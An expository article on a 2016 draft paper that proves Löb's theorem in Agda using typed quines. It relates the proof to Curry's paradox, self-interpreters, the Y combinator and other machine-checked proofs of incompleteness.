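# Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein's proof of Löb's theorem by typed quines

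## Löb's theorem, proofs as programs, and programs that contain their own code

Löb's theorem is a result in mathematical logic about formal systems that can reason about their own proofs. It states that if such a system proves "if X is provable, then X", then it also proves X. The German mathematician Martin Löb published it in 1955. In March 2016, Jason Gross, Jack Gallagher and Benya (also Benja) Fallenstein wrote a draft paper, *Löb's Theorem: A functional pearl of dependently typed quining*, which proves the theorem by writing programs. Functional programmers call a short, instructive example a "pearl", and a quine is a program that outputs its own source code. The paper's programs are in Agda, a programming language that doubles as a proof assistant, so a computer checks every step. The paper reaches the theorem in three ways: as a rule that one can safely add to a small language, from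 a built-in type that refers to itself, and from an operation that quotes code, with no built-in self-reference.

Gross writes in *lob*, the public repository for the code, that Fallenstein helped to start the quine-based formalisation at a decision theory workshop in June 2015. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) hosted the workshop. MIRI's *New report* (2015) explains that the institute's papers often cite Löb's theorem because it illustrates the self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world. The repository also holds an axiomatic version that follows Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*, a proof in drawings.

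The paper seems to have remained a draft. Gross's page of *Drafts* lists it as submitted to ICFP 2016, the International Conference on Functional Programming, but dblp's contents list for the proceedings, *21st ICFP 2016* (2016), includes several other pearls and not this one. ACM's full list of papers from that year's workshop on type-driven development, *TyDe 2016* (2016), doesn't include it either. Gross's complete list, *Papers and Presentations*, has entries up to August 2024 and still lists the paper separately from the published work. Bailitis, Kirst and Forster (2025) nevertheless cite the draft in *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Rocq* as the existing treatment of the theorem in Agda.

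### From "true" to "provable"

Gross and colleagues approach the theorem through an argument for the existence of Santa Claus. Let A be the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose that A is true. Then Santa Claus exists if A is true, and A is true by supposition, so Santa Claus exists. This proves that if A is true, then Santa Claus exists. But that is A itself, so A is true without any supposition, and Santa Claus exists. The same steps, starting from "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus does not exist", prove that Santa Claus does not exist.

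This is Curry's paradox. Haskell Curry, an American logician, published it in 1942, though Graham Priest notes in *Inference* (2021) that some medieval logicians knew related paradoxes. It is more troublesome than the liar paradox ("this sentence is not true") because it doesn't use negation. A logician willing to tolerate a few contradictions can accept the liar argument, but nobody can accept Curry's, which proves every sentence.

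The problem is usually attributed to the word "true". Alfred Tarski showed in the 1930s that a sufficiently expressive language cannot define its own truth predicate, which would be a predicate True such that True(A) is equivalent to A for every sentence A of that language. A theory of arithmetic can, however, express provability. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 how to code formulas and proofs as numbers, which lets the theory express "this formula has a proof" as a statement about numbers.

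So let the sentence be "if this sentence is provable, then X", and call it H, the Löb sentence. The old argument now stalls, because nothing licenses the step from "H is provable" to H. What the system can still show is that if H is provable, then X is provable too. To get from there to X it needs one further premise, that if X is provable then X. Given that premise the argument runs to its end and delivers X. With □X for "X is provable", Löb's theorem is

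□(□X → X) → □X.

Löb's paper answered the logician Leon Henkin's question of whether a sentence equivalent to its own provability is provable. Such a sentence is provable, because if H′ is equivalent to □H′, then the system proves □H′ → H′, and by the theorem it proves H′. If a system's axioms are sound, everything it proves is true, so every statement of the form □X → X is true. More surprisingly, the system can prove such a statement only if it can also prove X.

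The proof relies on three properties of □, called the derivability conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Löb obtained them by simplifying a set that Hilbert and Bernays used in 1939.

1. If the system proves A, it proves □A.
2. The system proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
3. The system proves □A → □□A.

The proof also uses the diagonal lemma, which says that for any property the system can express, there is a sentence provably equivalent to the claim that it has that property itself. This gives a sentence H that is provably equivalent to □H → X. By condition 1, the system proves □(H → (□H → X)), and two uses of condition 2 turn this into □H → (□□H → □X). Condition 3 gives □H → □□H, so the system proves □H → □X. With the premise □X → X, this gives □H → X, which is equivalent to H, so the system proves H. By condition 1 it then proves □H, and from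 □H and □H → X it proves X.

Löb's theorem can fail even when □ holds of exactly the provable sentences. Bailitis and colleagues recall that Mostowski, and later Bezboruah and Shepherdson, produced a predicate for which this happens, because the system cannot carry out the necessary reasoning about it.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem when X is a contradiction, ⊥. The statement □⊥ → ⊥ then means that ⊥ is not provable, or equivalently that the system is consistent. Löb's theorem becomes □(¬□⊥) → □⊥, so a system that proves itself consistent also proves a contradiction. A consistent system that satisfies the conditions therefore cannot prove that it is consistent.

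The outer boxes in the formula are easy to overlook. In a puzzle by Yudkowsky, someone reads the theorem as (□X → X) → X. By ordinary logic, this implies that every statement without a proof is true, so 2 = 1, which has no proof, would be true. The mistake is in the use of condition 1, which applies only to what the system has proved outright. If □X → X is only an assumption, then H depends on that assumption too, and the step from H to □H is invalid.

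Priest has a deeper objection to the standard way of distinguishing the two arguments. On that account, Curry's argument fails because some instances of "A is true if and only if A" are false. But the statements □X → X are all true and seem to follow from what "prove" means, so one might want an arithmetic that proves them all. Such arithmetics exist. They contain contradictions, but their logic stops a contradiction from implying everything. Löb's proof fails in them because modus ponens (the step from A and A → B to B) is not valid. Losing modus ponens is a serious drawback, and Gross and colleagues keep it. In their setting, modus ponens is applying a function to an argument, and a programming language that couldn't do this would be of little use.

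### Propositions as types

A type is a class of values, such as whole numbers or strings of text, and a function of type A → B takes a value of type A and returns one of type B. The Curry–Howard correspondence treats each proposition as a type and each of its proofs as a program of that type. A proof of "A implies B" is then a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A proposition is provable when its type has at least one member, and a false proposition's type has none.

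| Logic | Programming |
|---|---|
| Proposition | Type |
| Proof | Program |
| A implies B | Function from A to B |
| A and B | Pair of an A and a B |
| A or B | Value that is either an A or a B, with a tag |
| Contradiction (⊥) | Empty type |
| Code number of a proof | Syntax tree of a program |
| □X → X | Interpreter |

The correspondence holds only for programs that terminate. A function that calls itself forever can be given any return type, because it never returns a value. If it counted as a proof, everything would be provable. Languages for writing proofs are therefore total, meaning that every program in them terminates.

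Agda also has dependent types, which are types that depend on values. For example, "list of n numbers" is a different type for each n. A function that takes n and returns a list of n zeros has a result type that varies with its input, and under the correspondence such functions prove statements of the form "for every n". The paper needs dependent types because □X is one. It is the type of syntax trees of closed programs (programs with no undefined variables) whose type is X, so it depends on X, which is itself a piece of syntax.

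This helps explain the last row of the table. A function of type □X → X takes the code of a program of type X and returns a value of type X, as an interpreter does when it runs code. Löb's theorem is therefore directly relevant to whether a total language can contain an interpreter for itself.

The derivability conditions also become operations on code, which Gross and colleagues write as program constructors in an appendix. Condition 1 is quotation, which takes a finished program and returns its syntax tree. Condition 2 takes the syntax trees of a function and an argument and builds the tree of the application. Condition 3 is a function they call repr, after the Python function, which takes a syntax tree and returns a syntax tree for that syntax tree. They deliberately leave out a function of type A → □A, because it would have to recover source code from an arbitrary value, which is the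 same illegitimate step as in Yudkowsky's puzzle.

### Programs that contain their own code

What program corresponds to "if this sentence is provable, then X"? It must somehow contain its own code, and the paper warms up with Python programs that print themselves. The empty program does so trivially, since it prints nothing. Another opens the file in which it sits and prints the contents, which Gross and colleagues call "cheeky". The third does the work itself:

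```
T = 'T = %s\nprint(T %% repr(T))'
print(T % repr(T))
```

The first line stores a template, T, which is the text of the whole program with a hole, `%s`, in place of the template itself. In T, `\n` is a line break and `%%` becomes a single percent sign after substitution. On the second line, `repr(T)` produces T as it would appear in source code, including the quotation marks, and the operator `%` puts this into the hole. The result begins with `T = ` followed by the quoted template, which is the program's first line. After the line break comes `print(T % repr(T))`, which is the second line, so the output matches the program exactly.

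One can do without the assignment to T by handing the template to an anonymous function, which Python writes with the word `lambda`:

```
(lambda T: T % repr(T))('(lambda T: T %% repr(T))(%s)')
```

The value of this expression is a string, and the string is the expression's own source text.

Suppose next that Python had a function □ that takes the text of a type and returns the type of syntax trees of programs of that type. Put □ in front of `T % repr(T)`, both in the function and in the template, and the expression evaluates to a type φ that is equal to □φ. That is Henkin's sentence. Suppose also a function Π, which takes two types a and b and returns the function type a → b. The Löb sentence is then within reach:

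```
def Lob(X):
    T = '(lambda T: Π(□(T %% repr(T)), X))(%s)'
    φ = Π(□(T % repr(T)), X)
    return φ
```

The string `T % repr(T)` is the text of an expression that would build Π(□(…), X), with the same string inside, if evaluated. The string therefore names φ, the type the function returns, and □ applied to the string is the type of proofs of φ. So φ = □φ → X, or "if this sentence is provable, then X". When X is the claim that Santa Claus exists, φ is the harmless form of the sentence from the start of the argument. When X is ⊥, Gross and colleagues describe φ as the type of programs that prove the type theory consistent. Taken literally, φ is then Gödel's sentence, "this sentence is not provable", which systems of this kind prove equivalent to their own consistency.

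Nothing here loops. Python fills a hole in a string, □ wraps the string in a type, and the text inside stays text.

To get the "true" version, replace □ by a function Eval that takes the text of a type and returns the type itself. Eval plays the part of a truth predicate, since Eval applied to the text of A is just A. With a closing bracket that the draft's printed template lacks, the program is:

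```
def Tarski(X):
    T = '(lambda T: Π(Eval(T %% repr(T)), X))(%s)'
    φ = Π(Eval(T % repr(T)), X)
    return φ
```

To build φ, Python must first compute `Eval(T % repr(T))`. The string `T % repr(T)` is the text of an expression that builds Π(Eval(…), X), and evaluating that expression requires computing `Eval(T % repr(T))` again. The computation never ends, so Tarski never returns a type.

The loop shows only that the obvious way of computing φ fails. A cleverer Eval might avoid it, so Gross and colleagues use consistency to rule that out. If Tarski did halt, φ would be the same type as φ → X. A value x of type φ would then also be a function from φ to X, so applying x to itself would give an X. The function that does this for every x has type φ → X, and hence type φ, so applying it to itself gives a member of X. When X is ⊥, that member is a proof of a contradiction. So no Eval can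 make Tarski halt unless Martin-Löf type theory, the system they have in mind, is inconsistent.

This self-application is the core of the Y combinator, the standard device for getting recursion in a language that has only functions. Neel Krishnaswami points out in *Löb's theorem is (almost) the Y combinator* (2016) that the proof of Löb's theorem has nearly the same structure. They differ because the boxes make H take its own code as input in Löb's proof, rather than itself as in Curry's argument.

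Even if □, Π and Eval existed in Python, the Python version would still have a gap as a proof, because a string can contain anything and nothing guarantees that `T % repr(T)` is the text of a well-formed type. In Agda, Gross and colleagues replace strings with syntax trees. They define a small object language (the language under study) inside Agda, the metalanguage, and give each tree a type that records the type of the program it represents, so a tree for an ill-typed program cannot exist.

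## Löb's theorem as a rule added to a small language

The smallest object language in *Löb’s Theorem*, the 2016 draft, has only one way of forming a program, and that is Löb's theorem itself. With some names changed, the whole formalisation takes twelve lines of Agda:

```
data Type : Set where
  _‘→’_ : Type → Type → Type
  ‘□’   : Type → Type

data □ : Type → Set where
  Löb : ∀ {X} → □ (‘□’ X ‘→’ X) → □ X

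⟦_⟧ᵀ : Type → Set
⟦ A ‘→’ B ⟧ᵀ = ⟦ A ⟧ᵀ → ⟦ B ⟧ᵀ
⟦ ‘□’ A ⟧ᵀ   = □ A

⟦_⟧ᵗ : ∀ {X} → □ X → ⟦ X ⟧ᵀ
⟦ Löb f ⟧ᵗ = ⟦ f ⟧ᵗ (Löb f)

löb : ∀ {X} → □ (‘□’ X ‘→’ X) → ⟦ X ⟧ᵀ
löb f = ⟦ Löb f ⟧ᵗ
```

Quotation marks distinguish the object language's symbols from Agda's, and `Set` is Agda's type of types. The first block defines the object language's types, which are function types and the types □X. The second block defines the syntax trees that belong to □X. Its constructor Löb takes a tree f for a program of type □X → X and returns a tree for a program of type X. The arrow between these two trees is Agda's, so Löb is a rule of inference for the object language rather than an implication that the object language proves.

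The two functions written with double brackets interpret the language in Agda, turning each type into an Agda type and each program into a value of the corresponding Agda type. Object-language functions become Agda functions, and □X becomes the Agda type of syntax trees for programs of type X. A program of the language's empty type would become a value of Agda's empty type, so the language is consistent if Agda is.

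The key step is the line ⟦Löb f⟧ = ⟦f⟧(Löb f). Since f has type □X → X, its meaning ⟦f⟧ is an Agda function that takes a syntax tree of type □X and returns a value of type ⟦X⟧. Löb f is such a tree. The interpretation function calls itself only on f, which is a smaller tree, so the definition is not circular even though Löb f appears on both sides. On the right-hand side, Löb f is plain data that nothing evaluates, like the text inside a string in the Python quines.

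Löb f runs f on the code of Löb f. For example, suppose the language also has a type ℕ of numbers and a program `size` of type □ℕ → ℕ, which counts the constructors in a syntax tree. Then Löb size has type ℕ and computes the number of constructors in its own syntax tree, which is 2.

### What the twelve lines prove

Gross and colleagues claim that if a formalised type theory has a syntax for types, a syntax for terms that records each term's type, and a local interpretation, then one can add Löb as a constructor without making the theory inconsistent. They reject the suggestions that this code proves nothing or that it proves Löb's theorem for every language.

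An interpretation is local when it gives the meaning of each construct without case analysis on the construct's parts. The clause for function types above is local because it interprets A → B as the type of functions from ⟦A⟧ to ⟦B⟧, whatever A and B are. An interpretation that treated ⊥ → B as a special case and mapped it to a type with one member would not be local. Adding a constructor enlarges the type □X, but local clauses still work because they don't depend on how the parts were built. Extending a local interpretation to Löb therefore requires only a clause for Löb, and the one above suffices.

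Gross and colleagues checked particular languages in Agda, but they argue for this general claim in prose. The language of the twelve lines is also a very weak example. Each of its type constructors needs an existing type to start from, so it has no types, and therefore no programs. Gross and colleagues then add a type ⊤ ("true"), with a single program tt, and an empty type ⊥ ("false"). Even then the rule never applies, because it needs a program of function type and there are none. If there were any, the smallest couldn't be tt, whose type is ⊤, so it would have to be Löb f for some f. But f would then be a smaller program with a function type, □X → X, which is a contradiction. So tt is the extended language's only program.

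The rule therefore makes a difference only in richer languages, which have other ways of writing functions. The argument shows that the rule is safe to add to those languages, but doesn't derive it. Deriving it requires the self-referring type in the paper's next construction. Gross and colleagues call Löb's theorem "admissible", but logicians usually call a rule admissible when everything one can prove with it is already provable without it. Löb's theorem can fail to meet that definition here. In a language whose only program is a function of type □ℕ → ℕ that always returns 0, no program has type ℕ until one adds Löb.

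### Consistency, incompleteness and self-interpreters

With ⊤ and ⊥ in place, a few more lines give the main results. Here ¬A is short for A → ⊥.

```
soundness : ¬ □ ‘⊥’
soundness x = ⟦ x ⟧ᵗ

incompleteness : ¬ □ (‘¬’ (‘□’ ‘⊥’))
incompleteness = löb

no-interpreters : ¬ (∀ {X} → □ (‘□’ X ‘→’ X))
no-interpreters interp = löb (interp {‘⊥’})
```

The code uses the name "soundness" for the language's consistency, and the proof is the interpretation argument already given. A language with no programs would also be consistent, so Gross and colleagues prove "non-emptiness" by giving one program, tt.

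The incompleteness result is that the object language cannot prove its own consistency, ¬□⊥. As in arithmetic, this is Löb's theorem with ⊥ for X, so the proof is the single word `löb`, which would turn an object-language proof of ¬□⊥ into a member of Agda's empty type. Logicians usually call a theory incomplete if it neither proves nor refutes some sentence, and one further line shows that the language does not refute ¬□⊥ either. A refutation would be a program x of type ¬¬□⊥, whose meaning is an Agda function that turns any Agda proof of ¬□⊥ into a contradiction. Since `soundness` is such a proof, x cannot exist.

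Gross and colleagues prefer to sum up incompleteness as "some truths are inadmissible" rather than the usual "some truths are unprovable". They point out that unprovable truths are hardly surprising in intuitionistic logic, the constructive logic behind Agda. One inadmissible truth is that the object language is consistent, which can be proved in Agda but leads to a contradiction if assumed inside the object language. Gross and colleagues have in mind people who prove things by manipulating quoted syntax and want that syntax to cover every valid proof. However many constructors these people add, their syntax will never include the proof that it is consistent.

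A self-interpreter would be a program of type □X → X for every X. The proof that there is none uses only the case X = ⊥, where the interpreter's type is □⊥ → ⊥, the type of a consistency proof. So a language with Löb's rule can't interpret itself for the same reason it can't prove itself consistent. In the language whose only program is tt, both results are trivial, since it has no programs of function type. But the proofs use only Löb's rule and the interpretation, so they also work for any extension that keeps both.

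What goes wrong if one adds an interpreter anyway? Let interp be a constant of type □X → X for every X. The obvious clause for it is ⟦interp⟧ x = ⟦x⟧, and then

⟦Löb interp⟧ = ⟦interp⟧(Löb interp) = ⟦Löb interp⟧,

which unfolds to itself for ever. The tree Löb f was harmless as long as it was only data, but interp runs it. Agda's termination checker should reject the clause, because x comes from outside and need not be smaller than interp. A cleverer clause wouldn't help. However one interprets interp, applying `löb` to it at type ⊥ gives a member of the empty type.

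The same constant shows why the claim about adding Löb's rule needs a condition. A language whose only programs are tt and interp is consistent, because no program has type ⊥. It also has an interpretation, because running interp on a tree of type X requires only the meaning of a program of type X, and this process ends since X is a smaller type than □X → X. But if Löb's rule is added, Löb interp is a program of type ⊥.

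The clause for `interp` does no case analysis, so it satisfies the definition of locality as stated. Gross and colleagues also describe locality as the condition that no rule should need to know the full list of constructors. This stricter condition excludes `interp`, since the meaning of x could involve any constructor. It also excludes `size`, which is harmless, so it demands more than the rule needs.

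A total language can still run its own programs for a limited number of steps. Coquand's *Auto formalisation of Chaitin and of the surprise incompleteness Theorem* (2026) gives an example in Agda, for a system of arithmetic whose functions are all primitive recursive (roughly, those computable with loops whose length is fixed in advance). The system can't define an evaluator for its own programs, because the evaluator would not be primitive recursive. Claude, the AI model that wrote the Agda code, instead built a machine that executes a program one step at a time. For each function f, the system can define how many steps are enough to compute f on a given input, but it can't do this with a single definition for every f.

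### The self-interpreter for System Fω

In 2016, Matt Brown and Jens Palsberg published a self-interpreter for System Fω, a typed language in which every program terminates and types can take other types as arguments. Gross and colleagues cite it as evidence that Löb's theorem does not hold for every language. In a footnote based on private conversations with Brown, they explain why the self-interpreter does not contradict the result about interpreters, although it appears to.

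Brown and Palsberg's representation has syntax trees for programs but no separate syntax for types. It labels each tree with a type of the metalanguage, so the X in □X is an actual type, not syntax. If Löb's rule is written as □(□X → X) → □X, the inner □X belongs to the family of types being defined and stands to the left of an arrow. Agda rejects such definitions as "not strictly positive", because data types that contain functions on themselves can bring back the self-application in Curry's paradox. Dropping the inner box gives □(X → X) → □X. Interpreting this rule would require an operator that turns any function from X to X into a member of X, and applying that operator to the identity function on ⊥ gives a contradiction.

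The footnote sketches why the argument against interpreters doesn't apply to Fω. The Löb sentence is a type that mentions its own code, and there is no obvious way to write such a type in a representation that has no code for types. So totality alone does not rule out a self-interpreter, and whether one is possible depends largely on how a language represents its own programs. Bailitis (2024), in *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Coq*, notes that Andrej Bauer contributed a construction resembling Löb's theorem to the discussion that Brown and Palsberg started.

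### Formalisations for arithmetic and set theory

Gross and colleagues believed that their twelve lines were the shortest self-contained, machine-checked proof that one can add Löb's theorem to a language. They cite an earlier proof, also in Agda, which Simmons and Toninho gave in 2012 for a constructive logic of provability. Bailitis overlooks that proof in calling the work of Gross and colleagues the only mechanisation of the theorem known at the time.

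The work is much harder in Löb's own setting, where one has to write □ as a formula about coded proofs and then prove that the formula satisfies the derivability conditions. Someone designing a new language can instead add a constructor for each condition.

Paulson published the first machine-checked proof of the second incompleteness theorem in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* (2013), using the proof assistant Isabelle. The proof concerns a theory of hereditarily finite sets, which are finite sets whose members are also hereditarily finite. This theory is as strong as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard theory of the whole numbers, but makes coding easier. Even so, Paulson writes in *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* that the definitions needed just to state the theorem amount to a computer program of many pages.

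The condition □A → □□A is especially laborious to prove. It follows from a more general lemma, that the system proves α → □α for every Σ sentence α. A Σ sentence is roughly one asserting that some search succeeds, and □A qualifies because it asserts that a proof of A exists. To prove the lemma, Paulson needed an induction over the structure of Σ formulas, including ones with free variables, and long derivations inside the formal system. His proofs of both incompleteness theorems take just under 12,400 lines.

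Paulson did not go on to prove Löb's theorem, but the proof takes little extra work given the conditions. Bailitis derives the theorem from Paulson's results in the Isabelle file *Löb’s Theorem*, where the condition □A → □□A has a one-line proof. Bailitis and colleagues put the whole addition at 100 lines, 60 for the theorem and 40 for lemmas.

Bailitis and colleagues had looked for a less tedious route in the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq). They assume a version of Church's thesis as an axiom: for every function from numbers to numbers, some formula of arithmetic represents it. This quickly gives the diagonal lemma and a formula that holds of exactly the provable sentences, but these aren't enough for Löb's theorem, as Mostowski's predicate showed. Their slides illustrate the problem with the function that adds 1. The axiom supplies a formula φ(x, y) for it, and PA proves φ(n, n + 1)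 for each particular number n. But the axiom doesn't guarantee that PA proves the general statement that φ(x, x + 1) holds for every x. The derivability conditions need general reasoning of this kind because they concern arbitrary proofs.

The Rocq development therefore proves Löb's theorem for any predicate that meets the conditions. It also contains a candidate predicate, in an extension of PA with built-in list functions, which help because a proof is a list of formulas. Bailitis and colleagues have proved two of the three conditions for this predicate and leave the third, □A → □□A, to future work. The proof of the modus ponens condition alone took about 400 of the development's 2,600 lines.

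Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, prove all three conditions for ordinary arithmetic in the proof assistant Lean 4. Their base theory is a fragment of PA with restricted induction. To establish that the theory proves a statement, they show that the statement holds in every model of the theory and then apply Gödel's completeness theorem. They consider working directly with derivations hardly practical, because it would mean handling a formal system inside a formal system inside a formal system. They finished the second incompleteness theorem in September 2024 and added Solovay's theorem in April 2025. Solovay's theorem shows that a modal logic with Löb's theorem as an axiom captures exactly the general laws of provability in arithmetic.

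Saitou and Noguchi prove Löb's theorem both as a rule and as the implication □(□X → X) → □X inside the arithmetic. The rule corresponds to the constructor Löb. The small Agda language with ⊤ and ⊥ has a type for the implication but no proof of it, because the language has no programs of function type.

*Auto formalisation of Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem in Binary Recursive Arithmetic* (Coquand, 2026) reports an Agda proof of the second incompleteness theorem that has no unproved assumptions and runs to about 50,000 lines. Claude wrote all of the code in interaction with Coquand. Gross and colleagues also use Agda but need only one word for their version, so the choice of proof assistant doesn't explain the difference in length. Their proof is short because Löb's rule is already part of their language and Agda's data types take the place of coded proofs. Coquand's system has only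 arithmetic, so the code has to build the whole representation of proofs within it.

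## Deriving the theorem from a type that refers to itself

Gross and colleagues assume Löb's rule in the twelve-line language. Their next construction, about a hundred lines long, instead assumes that a type can refer to its own code, which lets them build Löb f from the language's other constructors.

This needs a richer object language, with functions and with types that can have holes, which are variables to be filled in later. The language also has a type whose members are the syntax trees of closed types (types without holes). In the twelve-line language, one could write □ only in front of a particular type. Here one can also write □v, where v stands for the code of some type not yet chosen, so □v → X is a type with one hole.

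### The Quine constructor

The constructor Quine takes a type φ(v) with a hole for the code of a closed type, and returns a closed type, Quine φ. Two more constructors convert between Quine φ and φ(⌜Quine φ⌝), which is φ applied to the code of Quine φ. Gross and colleagues compare this with a Python program that opens its own file and prints the contents, since in both cases the language supplies the source code and the programmer doesn't have to construct it. They leave out a constructor saying that the two conversions undo each other, because the proof doesn't need it.

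To get the Löb sentence, take □v → X for φ(v) and call the resulting type H. With □H short for □⌜H⌝, the two conversions are

```
toH   : (□H → X) → H
fromH : H → (□H → X)
```

In arithmetic, the diagonal lemma supplies this equivalence.

The interpretation function handles self-referring types with the clause ⟦Quine φ⟧ = ⟦φ⟧(Quine φ). Like the clause for Löb, it isn't circular, because the function calls itself only on φ and the Quine φ in parentheses is plain data. For H, the clause gives the type of Agda functions from □H to ⟦X⟧. That is also the meaning of □H → X, so both conversions can be the identity function.

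This works because only □ turns the code of a type into a type in this language. If one added Eval, the truth predicate from the Python example, Quine would also produce Curry's sentence, as a type C equivalent to C → ⊥. The interpretation would then fail, because ⟦C⟧ would be defined in terms of itself, as the type of functions from ⟦C⟧ to the empty type. With □ in place of Eval, the definition isn't circular because it stops at a syntax tree.

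### From H to X

Let f be a closed program of type □X → X. The proof has three steps, in which a dot stands for applying a quoted function to a quoted argument:

```
g     : □H → □X     g     = λv. (⌜fromH⌝ · v) · repr v
h     : H           h     = toH (f ∘ g)
Löb f : X           Löb f = fromH h ⌜h⌝
```

The program g turns any code v for a program of type H into code for a program of type X. Since fromH has type H → (□H → X), applying the quotation of fromH to v gives code for a program of type □H → X. That program takes an argument of type □H, and v has that type. Because g is assembling code, it supplies the code of v, which is repr v.

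Composing g with f gives a function from □H to X, and toH turns this function into a proof h of H. The last step converts h back into a function from □H to X and applies it to the code of h.

The three derivability conditions are all here, as constructors:

| Condition | Constructor | Use in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| If the system proves A, it proves □A | Quotation of a closed program | ⌜fromH⌝ and ⌜h⌝ |
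| □(A → B) → (□A → □B) | Quoted application | Both dots in g |
| □A → □□A | repr | repr v in g |

The derivation assumes the conditions and shows that, together with a self-referring type, they imply Löb's rule. It doesn't show that a given language satisfies them.

The Agda code is longer than three lines because the language has no rules of computation. Filling the hole in □v → X with the code of H gives a different syntax tree from □H → X, and nothing in the language makes the two equal. Gross and colleagues therefore add constructors that convert between them without changing what a program means. They also add constructors for moving a program into a context with more variables. They could have defined substitution as a recursive function on syntax trees, but they found the constructors easier, though more verbose.

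### The same equation again

In the twelve-line language, ⟦Löb f⟧ = ⟦f⟧(Löb f) was a stipulation. Here it comes out of a calculation:

```
⟦Löb f⟧ = ⟦fromH⟧ ⟦h⟧ ⟦⌜h⌝⟧
        = ⟦h⟧ h
        = ⟦f⟧ (⟦g⟧ h)
        = ⟦f⟧ (fromH h ⌜h⌝)
        = ⟦f⟧ (Löb f)
```

The second line holds because fromH means the identity function and the meaning of a quotation is the tree inside it. The third line unfolds h, which is toH (f ∘ g). The fourth holds because g takes the tree h and builds the tree that applies fromH to h and then applies the result to the quotation of h, which is the same tree as Löb f, constructor for constructor.

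So f again receives the code of the whole program. The program `size`, which counts constructors, would still compute the size of its own tree, but the result would be much larger than 2 because the tree contains h twice. The proofs of consistency and incompleteness carry over almost unchanged.

What Gross and colleagues derive is still a rule. There is a standard way to get from the rule to the implication □(□X → X) → □X inside the language. Call the implication L, and apply the rule to L itself. This requires a program of type □L → L, and the following one will do:

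```
λu. λv. v · (u · repr v)
```

Here u is code for L and v is code for □X → X. The program uses quoted application while two variables are free, but the constructor in this language allows only one. An appendix to the draft defines a larger language that also has Quine and in which quoted application is an ordinary function, so the method should work there.

### Building H from quotation

The third construction removes the Quine constructor and builds H as the Python programs did, from a template and a quoted copy of it. The template was a string in Python, but in a typed language it has to be a syntax tree with a type of its own. The template is a type with a hole for the template's own code. The hole's type must therefore be "code of a type with a hole", where the second hole also has that type, and so on. Written out in full, the template's type would be infinite.

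Classical logic avoids this by coding formulas as numbers. A number has no type recording what it codes, and whether it codes a well-formed formula comes up only later in the proof. Gross and colleagues keep the types but hide the troublesome one by letting the hole accept a pair consisting of a context (a list of the holes' types) and a type in that context. Every type with holes fits into such a pair, whatever its holes are, so all these pairs can share one finite type.

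Let K be the context with a single hole for the code of such a pair. The template S is then the type

```
□(cast v % repr v) → X
```

where v is the hole and % fills a hole, as in Python. The function cast takes a pair and tests whether its context is K. If so, it returns the type in the pair, and otherwise it returns a dummy. Now put the code of the pair (K, S) into the hole of S and call the result H. Inside the box, cast finds the context K and returns S, and % fills the hole of S with the code of (K, S). That gives H again, so H is □H → X once the expression inside the box has been worked out. The pair always has the right context, so it doesn't matter what the dummy is.

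The construction uses function types, pairs, an equality test for the single context K, and the function repr. It also uses types of syntax trees for contexts, types and programs, and syntax trees for all of these ingredients. The pairs and the equality test must also compute, because otherwise H would not unfold. Gross and colleagues conclude that one can prove Löb's theorem in any formalisation of dependent type theory that has these ingredients. They support this with one implementation, whose code accompanies the draft. The draft has only a sketch, because without rules of computation the code is long and hides the main idea.

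The types of syntax trees and repr remain built in. Gross and colleagues describe this as letting the compiler implement repr. Removing the assumption would require an object language with inductive types, which a programmer defines by listing constructors. The object language's own syntax would be one such type, and repr would be a recursive function on it. To quote the application of t to u, for example, repr would quote t and u and combine the results with the code of the application constructor. The draft leaves this as future work, so even the third construction assumes □A → □□A, the condition that is laborious to prove in arithmetic.

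### The Y combinator and recursion on code

Without the conversions, the proof looks like this beside the Y combinator:

```
Y f   = h h       where h = λs. f (s s)
Löb f = h ⌜h⌝     where h = λs. f (s · repr s)
```

A comment on *Löb’s Lemma*, a post by the mathematician Andrew Critch, compresses the theorem into one line of this kind and credits Krishnaswami. The comparison also shows where the Löb sentence H comes from. The variable s must have a type S that is equivalent to S → X in the Y combinator and to □S → X in Löb's proof, and H is the type s must have in Löb's proof.

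Y f unfolds to f (Y f), then to f (f (Y f)), and continues as long as f keeps using its argument. But Löb f passes f a piece of code and stops there, unless f can run code.

Stephen Kleene proved a recursion theorem for each case. The first gives, for every program f, a program u with u = f u, and the second gives a program u with u = f ⌜u⌝. If u in the second theorem has type A, then f must have type □A → A, so the theorem turns a program of type □A → A into one of type A, which is Löb's rule. Kavvos (2017) builds a typed programming language on this observation in *Intensionality, Intensional Recursion, and the Gödel-Löb axiom*. A revised version (Kavvos, 2021) gives the rule in the form closest to the draft's. If M has type A and may use a variable z of type □A, then "fix z in M" is a program of type A. It runs by replacing z in M with the quotation of the whole program, which is the equation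 for Löb f as a step of computation.

One example is a computer virus. A program `infect` takes viral code and a file, and returns either the file or an infected version of it. Applying the recursion rule to `infect` gives a virus that infects files with its own code.

Kavvos's language, unlike those in the draft, also has an interpreter, `eval`, of type □A → A for every A. Together with the recursion rule, `eval` gives every type a member, as `interp` did with Löb's rule, so the language is useless as a logic. Kavvos accepts this, as designers of ordinary programming languages do, and proves a weaker kind of consistency, namely that the rules of computation don't make all programs equal. One can also use `eval` to define the ordinary Y combinator. Gross and colleagues instead give up the interpreter to keep a language in which types can serve as propositions.

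Kavvos's work also shows why it matters that □X contains only closed programs. An operation might test whether a piece of code applies one program to another. It returns false on code that consists of a single variable u, but true if an application is substituted for u first. The result depends on the order of the steps, which makes true equal to false. Kavvos found this fault in an earlier system by Gabbay and Nanevski, and avoids it by allowing such operations to act only on closed code.

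### Can a proof refer to itself without H?

In November 2022, Critch asked on the forum LessWrong for a proof of Löb's theorem that refers to itself as a whole. Critch's *Open technical problem* argues that the theorem deserves a more intuitive proof because the theorem shows how agents can reason about each other without endlessly simulating each other. Critch thinks the Löb sentence is the confusing part of the usual proof, because people rarely meet a sentence that refers to itself but are used to documents that do, such as bylaws. The proof Critch wanted would begin by observing that this very proof proves C, infer that C is provable, and use □C → C to conclude C.

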